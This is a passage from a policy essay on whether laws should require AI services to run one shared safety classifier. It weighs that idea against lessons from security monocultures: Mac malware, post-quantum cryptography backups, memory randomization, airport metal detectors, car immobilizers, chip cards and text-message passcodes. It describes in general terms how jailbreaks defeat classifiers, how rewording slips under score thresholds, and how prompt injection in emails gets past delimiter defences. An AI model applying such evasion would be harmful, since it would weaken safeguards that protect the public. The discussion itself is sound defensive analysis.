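Security researcher Adam O'Donnell used similar reasoning to predict when criminals would start attacking Macs in large numbers. In 2008 there was very little malicious software for Macs, and people disagreed about whether Macs were more secure or just less common. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) treated the problem as an attacker's choice between two targets.

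Let f be the share of computers that aren't Macs and v the value of infecting one computer. O'Donnell assumed that every PC ran antivirus software, which stopped 80% of new malware, and that no Mac did. An attack on PCs then yields 0.2 × f × v, and an attack on Macs yields (1 − f) × v. The two are equal when f is 5/6, so criminals should switch to attacking Macs once Macs make up more than 1/6 of all computers.

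Attackers turned to Macs earlier than O'Donnell's equation had predicted. In April 2012, when the Mac's market share was about 11%, a malicious program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). In an interview with Andy Greenberg of Forbes, which MacSurfer reproduced, O'Donnell attributed the error to the assumption that antivirus software caught 80% of malware. The software had become more effective than that, which made unprotected Macs more attractive by comparison. In a March 2012 test, even the worst product caught 93.1% of samples. Greenberg put 93% into the equation and found that Macs would become worth attacking at a market share of 6.5%.

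The new figure doesn't fit well either, because Macs had passed 6.5% years before Flashback. Assuming about 88% would have matched the 11% share, but nobody could have known to choose that number in advance. The Mac's share was also uncertain. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) reported one estimate that Macs made up 9.7% of new computer sales at the end of 2010, while web traffic suggested they made up 11.7 to 17.6% of the computers in use in several countries.

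O'Donnell's model also left out the effort of learning to attack a new system, which would delay the switch, and differences in how well companies repair flaws. Flashback used a flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform, that Apple left open for 48 days after Oracle, Java's owner, fixed it. The model gets the direction of the switch right but predicts its timing poorly.

Later counts suggest that common targets can attract more than their share of attacks. Splunk's *Catching the Coldroot RAT* (2019) cites the testing firm AV-TEST, which counted 93,221 new malware variants for Macs in 2018 and 67.87 million for Windows. Windows had more than 700 times as many, although variant counts are a rough measure of how many computers were attacked. Attackers' interest in Macs has grown since then. In *Characterizing Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures in the macOS Threat Landscape*, Lastanao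 Miró, Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez (2026) collected 57,636 samples of Mac malware from 2006 to 2024 and described the Mac as an increasing target.

But popularity is not the only thing that attracts attackers. SensePost's *Apple vs Microsoft as a malware target.. stop saying market share* points out that the Code Red and Nimda worms attacked Microsoft's web server software, which did not have the largest share of its market. Geer and colleagues used Nimda as an example of the danger of monoculture. The two readings are compatible if F differs between designs, since a less common design can be the better target when it is easy enough to break.

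O'Donnell's model is most useful for AI rules in showing what happens to the services a mandate doesn't cover. Suppose nineteen of twenty equally valuable services run the required safeguard and one doesn't. Once the safeguard stops more than about 95% of attacks, the uncovered service is worth more to an attacker than the other nineteen together. A better safeguard therefore makes even small gaps in coverage more attractive to attackers, who have less reason to specialize against the safeguard while those gaps remain.

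### Harm from monoculture without an attacker

Writers on shared AI systems also often cite *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), in which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, available to both, that ranks them more accurately than either firm does. One firm, picked at random, hires first, and the other hires from whoever is left.

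Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when two firms can use the same hiring algorithm, their hires can be worse on average than if the algorithm had never existed. This can happen even when the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its choice, is for both to use the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm wrongly ranks a strong candidate third. If both firms follow it, they hire the first two names and miss that candidate. If the second firm used its own ranking instead, it might notice the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

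This harm doesn't depend on an unexpected shock, and nobody in the model is trying to cause it. The candidates don't study the algorithm or alter their applications to exploit its mistakes, so the proof can't show how much a shared AI safeguard would help attackers. The harm may be modest even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms take their competitors into account instead of following the algorithm's ranking.

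Each firm in the model makes a sensible choice, but together they end up with the same mistakes. AI companies have the same incentive to converge. They could all buy the best available classifier without any law requiring it, so a monoculture may form even if the government doesn't mandate a single safeguard.

Variety may not develop by itself even when everyone would benefit. *Software diversity* (Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, 2012) models two computer owners who share a vulnerability and can each pay to switch to different software. Each would like the other to switch. If switching costs half as much as the expected harm from sharing a flaw, then in one equilibrium each owner has a 75% chance of keeping their current software. They end up with the same software 62.5% of the time, sometimes because both have switched. Neti and colleagues conclude that people need some coordination as well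 as a choice of software, and that the different programs must have far fewer flaws in common.

A recent measure applies that last condition to AI models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) takes the smallest number of different attacks needed to break a chosen share of a group of models and divides it by the size of the group. If it takes two attacks to break 17 of 20 models, the score at 85% coverage is 2/20, or 0.1. In an experiment with models that read handwritten digits, training twenty different models on the answers of one "teacher" model substantially reduced the number of attacks needed, yet each model was individually about as easy to break as before. A regulator who tested every service separately could miss that kind of change.

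## The case for requiring results or several different controls

A government that worries about giving attackers a shared target can require every AI service to withstand attack and let each one decide how, or it can require a variety of safeguards. Supporters of these approaches want careless services to improve without every service running the same safeguard. Whether this is possible depends on how much variety costs and whether a regulator can measure protection without prescribing how to provide it.

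### Results instead of methods

Long before anyone regulated AI, Coglianese and Lazer distinguished three approaches to regulation in *Management-Based Regulation*. Technology-based regulation corresponds to mechanism mandates, and performance-based regulation corresponds to performance mandates. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan how they will meet a public goal but lets them decide what the plan contains. Coglianese and Lazer studied examples from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. California's SB 53 and the laws modeled on it are mostly management-based, since they require a company to write a safety framework and follow it.

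The best reason not to name a mechanism in a law is that mechanisms become outdated faster than laws change. Suppose a law requires twenty services to run version 3 of a classifier, and someone publishes a universal jailbreak for it. The services must keep running version 3 until officials approve a replacement. They may add other safeguards, but many will do no more than the law requires. If the law instead requires resistance to attack, the same jailbreak puts all twenty in breach, and each can install whatever fixes the problem that day. The strongest safeguards on FAR.AI's leaderboard had gone through more than a year of attack and repair, so a law that named their launch versions would have required safeguards without those repairs.

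Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting an agency keep the list of approved safeguards, but agencies can be slow too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which chose AES, began its search for encryption that resists quantum computers in December 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. Reviewing a classifier wouldn't take that long, but even an eight-week review would leave a known jailbreak working for too long.

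Coglianese himself, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), calls the reasons for using performance rules "largely theoretical and conjectural", because researchers have produced little evidence about how well the rules work. He also shows that their results depend on how they are designed, including how close the required outcome is to the regulator's real goal and who has to prove compliance.

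For AI rules, it matters what the regulator measures and who has to prove that a safeguard works. The goal is fewer attacks carried out with AI's help, but nerve agent attacks are too rare for a count of them to show whether safeguards work. A regulator therefore has to use an indirect measure, such as how long a test team takes to get past the safeguards. A company can legally run an untested safeguard if the government has to prove that it is weak, but not if the company has to prove that it is strong.

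### Measuring protection when attackers adapt

Coglianese warns that performance rules can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. AI safeguards are a hard case for such rules because an attacker who learns what a safety test covered can try something else. Chimney smoke is an easier case, since an inspector who measures it today can expect similar smoke tomorrow, at least if the owner is honest.

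Even without that problem, a test in which every attack fails may not show that a safeguard will stop a persistent attacker. If testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, that limit is 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be equally confident that this chance is no more than 1%, the testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row. Automated testing can reach such numbers, as FAR.AI's did, but the result covers only attacks like the ones in the test.

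Rescorla explains that new attacks are hard to rule out because nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. Many models also respond differently when they receive the same input twice. A system that behaves well in testing may therefore still misbehave, especially when someone is designing inputs to make it do so.

This is a good argument against relying on a single test before release, but it doesn't favor mechanism mandates, since a regulator that requires a classifier also has to find out whether it works. A better response is to combine a performance test with management duties. The test would set a minimum standard against known attacks, and the duties would require companies to keep looking for jailbreaks and repair them within a set time. A regulator can't measure resistance to an attack that nobody has invented,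 but it can check how long a company's last ten repairs took. Management duties alone would be weaker, because a company could comply by carrying out a poor plan in full.

Testing also costs money. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, advises regulators to weigh the cost of measurement and the burden on small businesses, and to consider large penalties where evasion is likely. At an assumed $300 an hour, a test with 200 hours of expert access costs $60,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a company with five employees might not be able to pay it for every release.

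### Letting each firm choose

A performance rule allows variety but doesn't guarantee it, because firms may all buy the same safeguard that passes the test. A regulator that wanted variety would have to monitor market shares and perhaps cap them, as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems.

Businesses that considered mixing operating systems after 2003 mostly decided against it. The Slammer worm had disrupted operations at Continental Airlines, but Andre Gold, its head of information security, told eWeek that the airline would have needed specialized staff for each kind of system. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said diversity makes the cost of ownership "skyrocket". A security executive at a financial institution worried that diversifying would use up the money needed to secure the systems.

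Those problems come from running several systems inside one organization. Twenty AI companies that each run one safeguard avoid most of them, because each company's staff need to understand only their own. But the regulator's testers have to understand all twenty, and each design gets less scrutiny than a single shared one would. The designs will also differ in quality, and an attacker who needs to defeat only one of them will look for the worst one that passed.

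### A reserve with a different design

A standard can also include a backup design in case the first one fails. In March 2025, NIST (2025) chose the algorithm HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, its main standard for setting up encrypted connections. Both let two computers agree on a secret key over a public network and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM relies on hard problems involving structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead, so a mathematical discovery that broke one algorithm might leave the other secure.

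NIST wanted to avoid a situation in which one breakthrough "will leave no viable standard", according to *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025). NIST considered four candidates, none of which shared ML-KEM's foundations. A different foundation did not guarantee security, since researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, during the selection, and its own designers advised people to stop using it. NIST chose HQC over another candidate, BIKE, because it had more confidence in HQC's security, even though HQC's encrypted messages are about three times as long.

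HQC, the reserve, needs more data and computing than ML-KEM, the main standard. At the lowest security level, HQC's public key and encrypted message total 6,746 bytes, compared with 1,568 for ML-KEM. That matters little while HQC stays in reserve. The larger burden is the years of work needed to develop and check a second design that most people may never use.

An attack published in late 2026 showed why the timing of that work matters. On November 30, Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for digital signatures. The attack is nowhere near practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. The attack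 gains an advantage only as each component of the lattice grows, whereas the standards keep the components at a fixed size and add more of them. NIST (2026) remains confident in both standards, but the cryptographers expect the attack to improve. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

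If the attack had been practical, NIST would have had no finished alternative for key exchange. HQC was still under development as of October 2026, and NIST planned no other backup, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). ML-KEM had spread to Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). CIRG urged standards bodies to prioritize diverse designs "even at some cost in efficiency". It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes with different foundations now instead of keeping one in reserve.

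In August 2024, NIST finalized SLH-DSA, an alternative to ML-DSA for digital signatures. It doesn't use lattices, but at the middle and top security levels even its smallest signatures are five to six times as large as ML-DSA's. The National Security Agency (NSA) doesn't approve it for national security systems, although it allows some other hash-based schemes for signing software. A large customer can largely recreate a monoculture by approving only some of the standardized schemes.

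An AI regulator could copy the arrangement by requiring services to keep a second, differently built classifier in reserve. For example, the main classifier might check the text of requests and answers, while the reserve monitors the model's internal activity for warning signs. Suppose repairing the main classifier takes 20 days and switching to the reserve takes one. If a jailbreak that defeats the main classifier has probability t of also defeating the reserve, the services stay exposed for 1 + 19t days on average. That is one day if jailbreaks never transfer to the reserve, but 10.5 days if half of them do.

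A reserve classifier doesn't at first reduce what an attacker gains by breaking the main one, since every service still runs the main one. But unlike letting firms choose, it need not leave some services weaker than others for an attacker who needs to get past only one. It works only if services can switch quickly and if someone keeps attacking the reserve before criminals have a reason to. Otto reports that after the lattice results, the NSA advised that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength.

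### A different secret in each copy

The easiest way to add variety is to keep one design and change a detail in every copy. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would do this with address space layout randomization, which puts important parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory. Geer saw this as vindication, and eWeek reported that the technique would block most of the buffer overflow tricks used in about two thirds of worm attacks.

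A buffer overflow works roughly like this:

1. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, but doesn't check the input's length.
2. The attacker sends more than fits. The excess overwrites nearby memory, including the address of the instruction that the program should run next.
3. The attacker replaces that address with the address of code that is useful to them, and the program runs it.

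Without randomization, that code has the same address on every copy of the same software, so an attacker can find it once, on their own computer, and use the same message to take over every machine. Randomization moves the code by a random amount on each computer. The flaw is still there, but the address in the message is wrong on nearly every other machine, and the program there usually just crashes.

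If randomization can put a program's code in any of 256 positions in memory, a worm that makes one guess on each of a million vulnerable computers takes over about 3,900 of them. It probably crashes programs on most of the rest, which defenders will notice. Someone determined to break into one particular computer has much better odds, because 256 guesses are enough if the position stays the same and the program restarts after each crash. Randomization therefore protects mainly against attackers who target many computers. It also fails if another flaw reveals the position, and it does nothing against attacks that don't depend on the position, such as tricking the user into installing a program.

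Randomizing memory positions adds little direct work for Microsoft, because it still maintains a single system and each computer can choose its own positions. However, programs must be able to run from any position.

### What an AI safeguard could keep secret

The same idea can work on a classifier only if a successful attack depends on something that differs between copies. Several things could serve this purpose, but none is as suitable as a memory address.

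Private thresholds are the easiest to set up and probably the weakest. Suppose each service blocks anything that the shared classifier scores above a secret threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. A harmful request that scores 0.5 passes at some services and fails at others, but if the attacker rewords it until it scores 0.39, it passes everywhere. An attack that relies on a memory address, by contrast, works only where that address is exactly right. Services with looser thresholds are also easier targets for an attacker who needs to get past only one service, and those with stricter thresholds refuse more harmless requests.

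Each service could train its own copy of the safeguard on different examples of harmful and harmless requests, so that the copies make different mistakes. This makes the copies differ more deeply than randomizing addresses does, but it costs more and the benefit is less certain. All the copies are trained to recognize the same thing, so a jailbreak that works on one may well work on the others, and the benefit depends on how often that happens. Each copy also needs its own testing, and some will turn out worse than the rest.

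Undisclosed tests apply the idea to evaluations, where the developer may be the one with a reason to cheat. Suppose a regulator has 5,000 test requests and draws 200 at random for each evaluation. A developer who has memorized the 200 from the last evaluation will see only about eight of them in the next. But if developers record and share the requests they see, 17 evaluations will expose about half of the collection, so the regulator has to keep writing new ones.

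An AI agent can be protected by a secret more like a memory address. The developer can put each email the agent reads between markers that contain a new random string, and train the model to treat everything between them as information, never as instructions. An attacker who puts a fake closing marker in an email then fails unless they have guessed the string. But the attacker may not need a fake marker if the email can get the model to follow instructions inside the real ones, much as some attacks on Vista didn't need an address.

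A wrong guess also sets an attacker back less on an AI service than in an overflow attack. A failed overflow often crashes the program, while a blocked request usually produces only a refusal, and the attacker can try again. Secrets in AI safeguards will therefore protect much better if the service also limits repeated attempts, for example by suspending accounts that keep probing the classifier.

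## What attackers did when a safeguard became compulsory: aircraft, cars and payments

The arguments for a common minimum, for variety and for hidden differences all depend on what attackers do once a safeguard is everywhere. They may study it until they can beat it, move to something it doesn't protect, or give up. Governments, banks and card networks have made other safeguards compulsory on known dates, so researchers can compare the years before and after. Economists and criminologists have closely studied two of these safeguards, airport metal detectors and engine immobilizers. For chip cards and passcodes sent by text message, most of the evidence is industry totals and official statements, which are much weaker evidence about causes.

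### Metal detectors in airports

In 1972 an American passenger could walk from the curb to the gate without showing a boarding pass. In *The Year of the Skyjacker*, Koerner counts at least 130 commercial flights hijacked in the United States during a five-year wave that was then ending. Physical screening of every passenger became mandatory on January 5, 1973, and airports in other countries soon installed metal detectors too.

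Hijackings fell almost at once. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives a worldwide average of more than 16 per quarter before 1973 and a lasting drop of almost 11 per quarter afterwards. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, the economist William Landes forecast that without screening the United States would have had 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, when only 11 took place. His forecast also assumed that hijackers' chance of arrest would have stayed at its 1972 level. He reports that the authorities caught 60% of hijackers in 1972 and all of them from 1973 to 1976, so better policing may explain some of the drop.

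When hijackings fall, the attackers may have switched to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for such switches in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent history of all kinds, with an added term for the period after a new policy begins. If hijackings drop in 1973 by more than this history predicts, Enders and Sandler attribute the difference to the metal detectors introduced that year. They also attribute any unexplained rise in kidnappings to the detectors.

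Sandler summarizes the results for an average quarter after the detectors arrived:

- 14 fewer hijackings
- almost 12 more hostage-takings that didn't involve aircraft
- 7 more assassinations

These three changes add up to about five more attacks per quarter, though the sum leaves out attacks on diplomats, which Enders and Sandler found had also fallen. Similarly, after the US government fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the embassies increased. Sandler considers these substitutes worse for society than the attacks they replaced.

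The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. State Department counts, which Sandler reprints, show 264 international terrorist attacks in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973. When the total changes that much in a year, attributing a dozen hostage-takings per quarter to metal detectors depends heavily on the model. There is little other research to check it against. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, looked through more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found seven that evaluated a policy with even moderate rigor.

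CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* reports the same review's combined results from five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time, other attacks rose by about 6.8, and the net change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely count the same events and are not five independent pieces of evidence for displacement.

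### Which hijackers gave up

Many hijackers in those years were not terrorists. They wanted a free trip to Cuba, a ransom or political asylum. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, separated them by motive, using detailed records of 828 attempts before 1986. They measured the hazard, which is roughly the chance that the next attempt will happen on a given day if it hasn't happened yet. Their results appear as coefficients on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they look like this:

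| Attempts | Change in hazard after February 1973 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% lower | Yes |
| Flights from US airports | 80% lower | Yes |
| Flights from other countries | 48% lower | Yes |
| Without a terrorist motive | 63% lower | Yes |
| With a terrorist motive | 47% lower | No |

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the new measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. The evidence that terrorists weren't deterred is thin. The estimate rests on 123 attempts, and the gap between 63% and 47% is small enough to be chance, as they acknowledge. They also couldn't separate the effect of the metal detectors from that of other measures introduced in the same two months, including police at the checkpoints.

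Even so, a difference between the two groups would make sense, because displacement needs a substitute that serves the same purpose, and many hijackers didn't have one. Someone who wanted to reach Cuba had little use for a hostage in an office building, but a terrorist group that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners could get either by seizing a building. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms that switch to a similar product when the price of one rises.

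The detectors also seem to have reduced copycat hijackings. Holden, cited by Dugan and colleagues, found that each successful ransom hijacking in the United States between 1968 and 1972 prompted an average of two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days, while failed hijackings prompted none. After the measures of 1973, the estimated chance that a hijacking from a US airport would succeed fell from 30% to 5%, so there were far fewer successes to copy.

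### The attack that came 28 years later

Some attackers did specialize. Sandler describes them replacing metal guns and hand grenades with plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid, which the detectors couldn't find. Other groups then learned each trick from news reports. But these methods didn't bring hijackings back to their early 1970s rate, and Dugan and colleagues found no hijackings from US airports between 1991 and 1999.

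On September 11, 2001, nineteen men passed through airport checkpoints and hijacked four aircraft. Nine were flagged for extra screening but still allowed to board, according to Government Executive's *Panel highlights FAA failures before terrorist attacks* (2004). At least two apparently carried utility knives. Federal guidelines didn't prohibit pocket knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a hijacker could bring a weapon through without breaking the rule. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 3* found that the hijackers had evaded or defeated all four security layers it examined.

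Having the same rules at every airport was part of the problem. The hijackers boarded at three airports on the same morning, and the same limit on blades applied at each one. A traveler could also learn what the checkpoints allowed by flying. Still, if knife rules had varied between airports, all nineteen men would probably have gone to the most permissive one, since they needed only a few aircraft. A ban on all blades would have been a more direct remedy.

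### Engine immobilizers in cars

A car thief in the early 1990s could often start a car by joining wires behind the ignition lock. An immobilizer prevents this by blocking the car's electrical circuits unless the right key is present. The key contains a transponder, a small chip that identifies it to the car by radio. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that required an immobilizer in every new passenger car sold from October 1998. Its detailed specifications came close to a mechanism mandate, though manufacturers could still buy transponders of different designs.

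van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied the effect in the Netherlands, where the share of new cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. They used records of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008 and followed 24 common models. The comparison works because a car's year of manufacture decided whether it had an immobilizer, however likely thieves were to want it. Different models also got the device in different years, which helps to separate its effect from anything else that happened in a particular year. The calculation allows for a car's age and model as well.

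Van Ours and Vollaard report that the engine immobiliser reduced a car's theft risk by 72% and that thefts of older cars without it rose by 26%, leaving a net reduction of 46%. These percentages are inaccurate because they come directly from coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which approximate percentage changes only when the changes are small. Properly converted, the coefficients mean a 51% fall in theft risk for cars with the device, a 30% rise in thefts of older cars without it, and a net reduction of 37%. The version published later, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%.

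Even the corrected net figure doesn't describe all car thefts in every year. The 37% in the regression compares the theft risk of a car with an immobilizer to the risk before any car of that model had one. Suppose thefts of protected cars fall by 37% and thefts of unprotected cars rise by 30%, from the same starting risk. Total thefts then stay above their original level until about 45% of the cars on the road have the device. This may not have happened in practice, because the estimate of displacement is imprecise and the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as large. But the example shows how a safeguard that spreads slowly can at first move harm to people who don't have it.

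The problem shrank as owners scrapped their old cars. Twenty years after immobilizers first appeared, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third of American cars. Thieves don't seem to have moved to motorcycles, because motorcycle thefts had been falling since at least 1995.

The safeguard reduced theft most among the cars that had been least at risk. Thefts fell by about half in the two cheapest classes of car. In the most expensive class, the estimated fall was about 15%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Van Ours and Vollaard think that people who steal cheap cars mostly want a joyride or a lift home, while professionals steal expensive ones to sell. Joyriders gave up when hot-wiring stopped working, but professionals had a reason to find another way to steal cars.

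Thieves found several ways around the engine immobiliser. Some took keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms, and others could haul the car away on a flatbed truck. About ten years after the device came in, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, so it was of little use to a casual thief. Van Ours and Vollaard nonetheless warn that a uniform rule "invites offenders to focus their efforts on overcoming this one hurdle".

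The device was still worth requiring. The 2016 version puts its cost at 50 euros per car and calculates that fitting it to 34 cars prevents one theft, for a total of 1,700 euros. Estimates of a stolen car's cost to society range from about 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

### A transponder that many makes shared

*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) broke the security of an immobilizer transponder used in most Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. The conference organizer USENIX accepted the paper in 2013, but the High Court in London prohibited the researchers from publishing key sections, and the paper didn't appear until 2015.

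In a lecture, Garcia named two other chips among the main ones used in immobilizers between 2012 and 2015. Researchers had published attacks on them in 2005 and 2012. Carmakers could choose among designs from three suppliers, but independent researchers had broken all three, which is discouraging for a regulator who wants variety.

The effect of these publications is hard to see in theft figures. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) reports that the US vehicle theft rate fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020, a period that ends five years after the Megamos paper appeared. Thefts of vehicles with immobilizers fell by 80% relative to a matched control group. These figures are American, so they are weaker evidence about the European makes that relied most on Megamos. Vehicle thefts in England and Wales rose from the mid-2010s, but police and insurers mostly blamed devices that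 relay the signal from a keyless fob, a convenience feature introduced later.

Thefts surged most among cars without an immobilizer. From about 2021, videos on social media showed a simple way to start certain Hyundai and Kia cars that the companies had sold in the United States without one, and thefts of those models rose steeply. Canada had required immobilizers since 2007, so new Hyundais and Kias sold there had them as standard.

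### Chip cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies the stripe can clone the card. A chip uses a secret that is hard to extract to produce a new code for each payment. In Britain, the card networks made chips nearly compulsory by changing who paid for fraud. From January 2005, a shop or bank that hadn't adopted chips had to cover any fraud losses a chip would have prevented. From February 2006, most shoppers also had to enter a PIN.

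The British card industry's annual fraud figures, in millions of pounds, show what followed:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 | 37 |
| Online, telephone and mail orders | 151 | 328 | 221 | 432 |
| All card fraud, including other types | 505 | 610 | 341 | 618 |

Counterfeiting at first increased because criminals used copies of British cards abroad. The cards still had a magnetic stripe so that they would work in countries whose shops and cash machines didn't read chips. Losses abroad on British cards rose from about £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008. Counterfeit losses then dropped as more countries adopted chips and banks became better at spotting suspicious payments.

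Fraud without the physical card rose instead. An online shop receives only a typed card number, so the chip doesn't help. Total losses were about a third lower in 2011 than in 2004, but by 2016 they were higher than before chips, and online, telephone and mail orders made up 70% of them. Displacement from fraud with physical cards doesn't explain all of the increase. People bought far more online in 2016 than in 2004, so fraud would have grown even if every shop had kept the magnetic stripe. The British figures have no control group that could separate the two causes.

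The United States changed its liability rules much later, in October 2015, and Federal Reserve estimates show the same split. In-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total losses went up slightly.

The chip system itself had a flaw. In 2010 researchers at Cambridge showed that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing the PIN, and in 2011 criminals in France were doing so with about 40 stolen cards. Banks lost less than 600,000 euros. These criminals had specialized against a design that much of the world shared, but they stole a tiny fraction of what criminals were taking through channels that the chip didn't cover.

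### Passcodes by text message

From August 2009 the Reserve Bank of India required an additional check for online card payments, beyond the details printed on the card. Banks could have used several methods, but most settled on a one-time passcode, a short number sent by text message that the customer types in to approve the payment. This left India with something close to a monoculture. The central bank later observed that it had never required a particular method and that the industry had mainly adopted text messages.

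Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, told banks to introduce a second check for online banking by the end of 2006. The banks used text messages and small devices that generated codes.

A passcode stops someone who has only a stolen card number or password, but not someone who can persuade the customer to reveal the passcode too. In a typical attack, the customer enters a password on a fake banking site, the fraudster immediately enters it on the real one, and the bank sends a genuine passcode, which the customer also types into the fake site. Other fraudsters simply phone the customer, claim to work at the bank and ask for the passcode. Neither attack requires breaking any technology, and both can work against nearly every bank that uses typed passcodes.

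Fraudsters were already relaying customers' security codes when Singapore's rule came in. In July 2006, a fake Citibank site did this with codes that American business customers generated on their security devices. The damage in Singapore became obvious in December 2021, when text messages that seemed to come from the bank OCBC led customers to a fake site. About 790 people lost a total of S$13.7 million.

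Regulators responded in stages. In January 2022 Singapore's banks agreed to stop putting links in text messages and emails to retail customers, and to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, an app-based replacement for the passcode. In July 2024 the Monetary Authority and the banks' association announced that the major retail banks would stop accepting passcodes for logins by customers who had activated a token. A customer who uses a token has no passcode to give a caller, but the caller can still talk the customer into approving a fraudulent request.

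India has widened its rule and still allows passcodes sent by text message, along with fingerprints, app-based tokens and other methods. Its new directions, which took effect on April 1, 2026, generally require two different checks for digital payments. Unless the payment is made in person with a card, at least one check must be unique to the transaction. Banks may add checks for payments that look risky. If a customer loses money because a bank didn't follow the directions, the bank must compensate them in full.

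No before-and-after study isolates the effect of passcodes on fraud in either country. Passcodes must have blocked many attempts to use stolen card numbers, but digital payments grew enormously in the same years, and reported losses combine passcode theft with scams in which the customer sends the money willingly. The passcode case is good evidence that attackers specialize, but we can learn little from it about whether the requirement left customers worse off.

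### The four safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Net effect on harm | Time until a specialized attack mattered | Was a shared design at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors | Far fewer hijackings, but no clear change in total attacks | 28 years for the worst attack, with smaller ones earlier | Partly, because every checkpoint allowed short blades |
| Immobilizers | About 40% less theft in the Dutch study | About 10 years | Perhaps a little, though researchers broke all three main chips |
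| Chip cards in Britain | Losses a third lower by 2011, but higher than before by 2016 | About 5 years, with small losses | Hardly, since most losses came through uncovered channels |
| Text-message passcodes | Unknown | Almost none | Yes, because one trick worked against nearly every bank |

In three of the four cases, displacement did more measurable damage than specialization for at least the first several years. Attackers took hostages in buildings, stole older cars or used card numbers online because those options were easier than beating the new safeguard. This supports wide coverage, the main remedy proposed by advocates of a common minimum. A fall in the crime a safeguard targets can also be badly misleading, because a regulator who counts only hijackings or counterfeit cards misses the crimes attackers switched to.

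Attackers needed to invest less to defeat passcodes than to defeat the other safeguards. Defeating an immobilizer took technical skill, and each theft still required someone to stand next to the car. A fraudster could copy a fake website for almost nothing and send the link to thousands of people from another country. In the attacker's break-even calculation, the first success cost little and each further one cost even less, which is probably why attackers specialized within months instead of years.

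These time scales don't transfer directly to AI. A jailbreak is text, so once one person has found it, others may only need to copy and paste it. Gleave estimates that an expert needs weeks to break the best current safeguards, whereas car thieves needed a decade. The risks to attackers also differ. Someone in another country who tests prompts against a classifier risks an account suspension, while hijackers risked prison or death at every attempt. For several years after 1972, American authorities caught every hijacker.

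AI companies have some advantages over carmakers. A car keeps its transponder for life, which van Ours and Vollaard assumed to be about 14.5 years, while an AI company can replace a classifier on every server in a day. It can also apply a new safeguard to all its users at once. Dutch thieves could choose between protected and unprotected cars of the same model for years, but the equivalent period for AI might last only a few weeks, while companies comply at different times.

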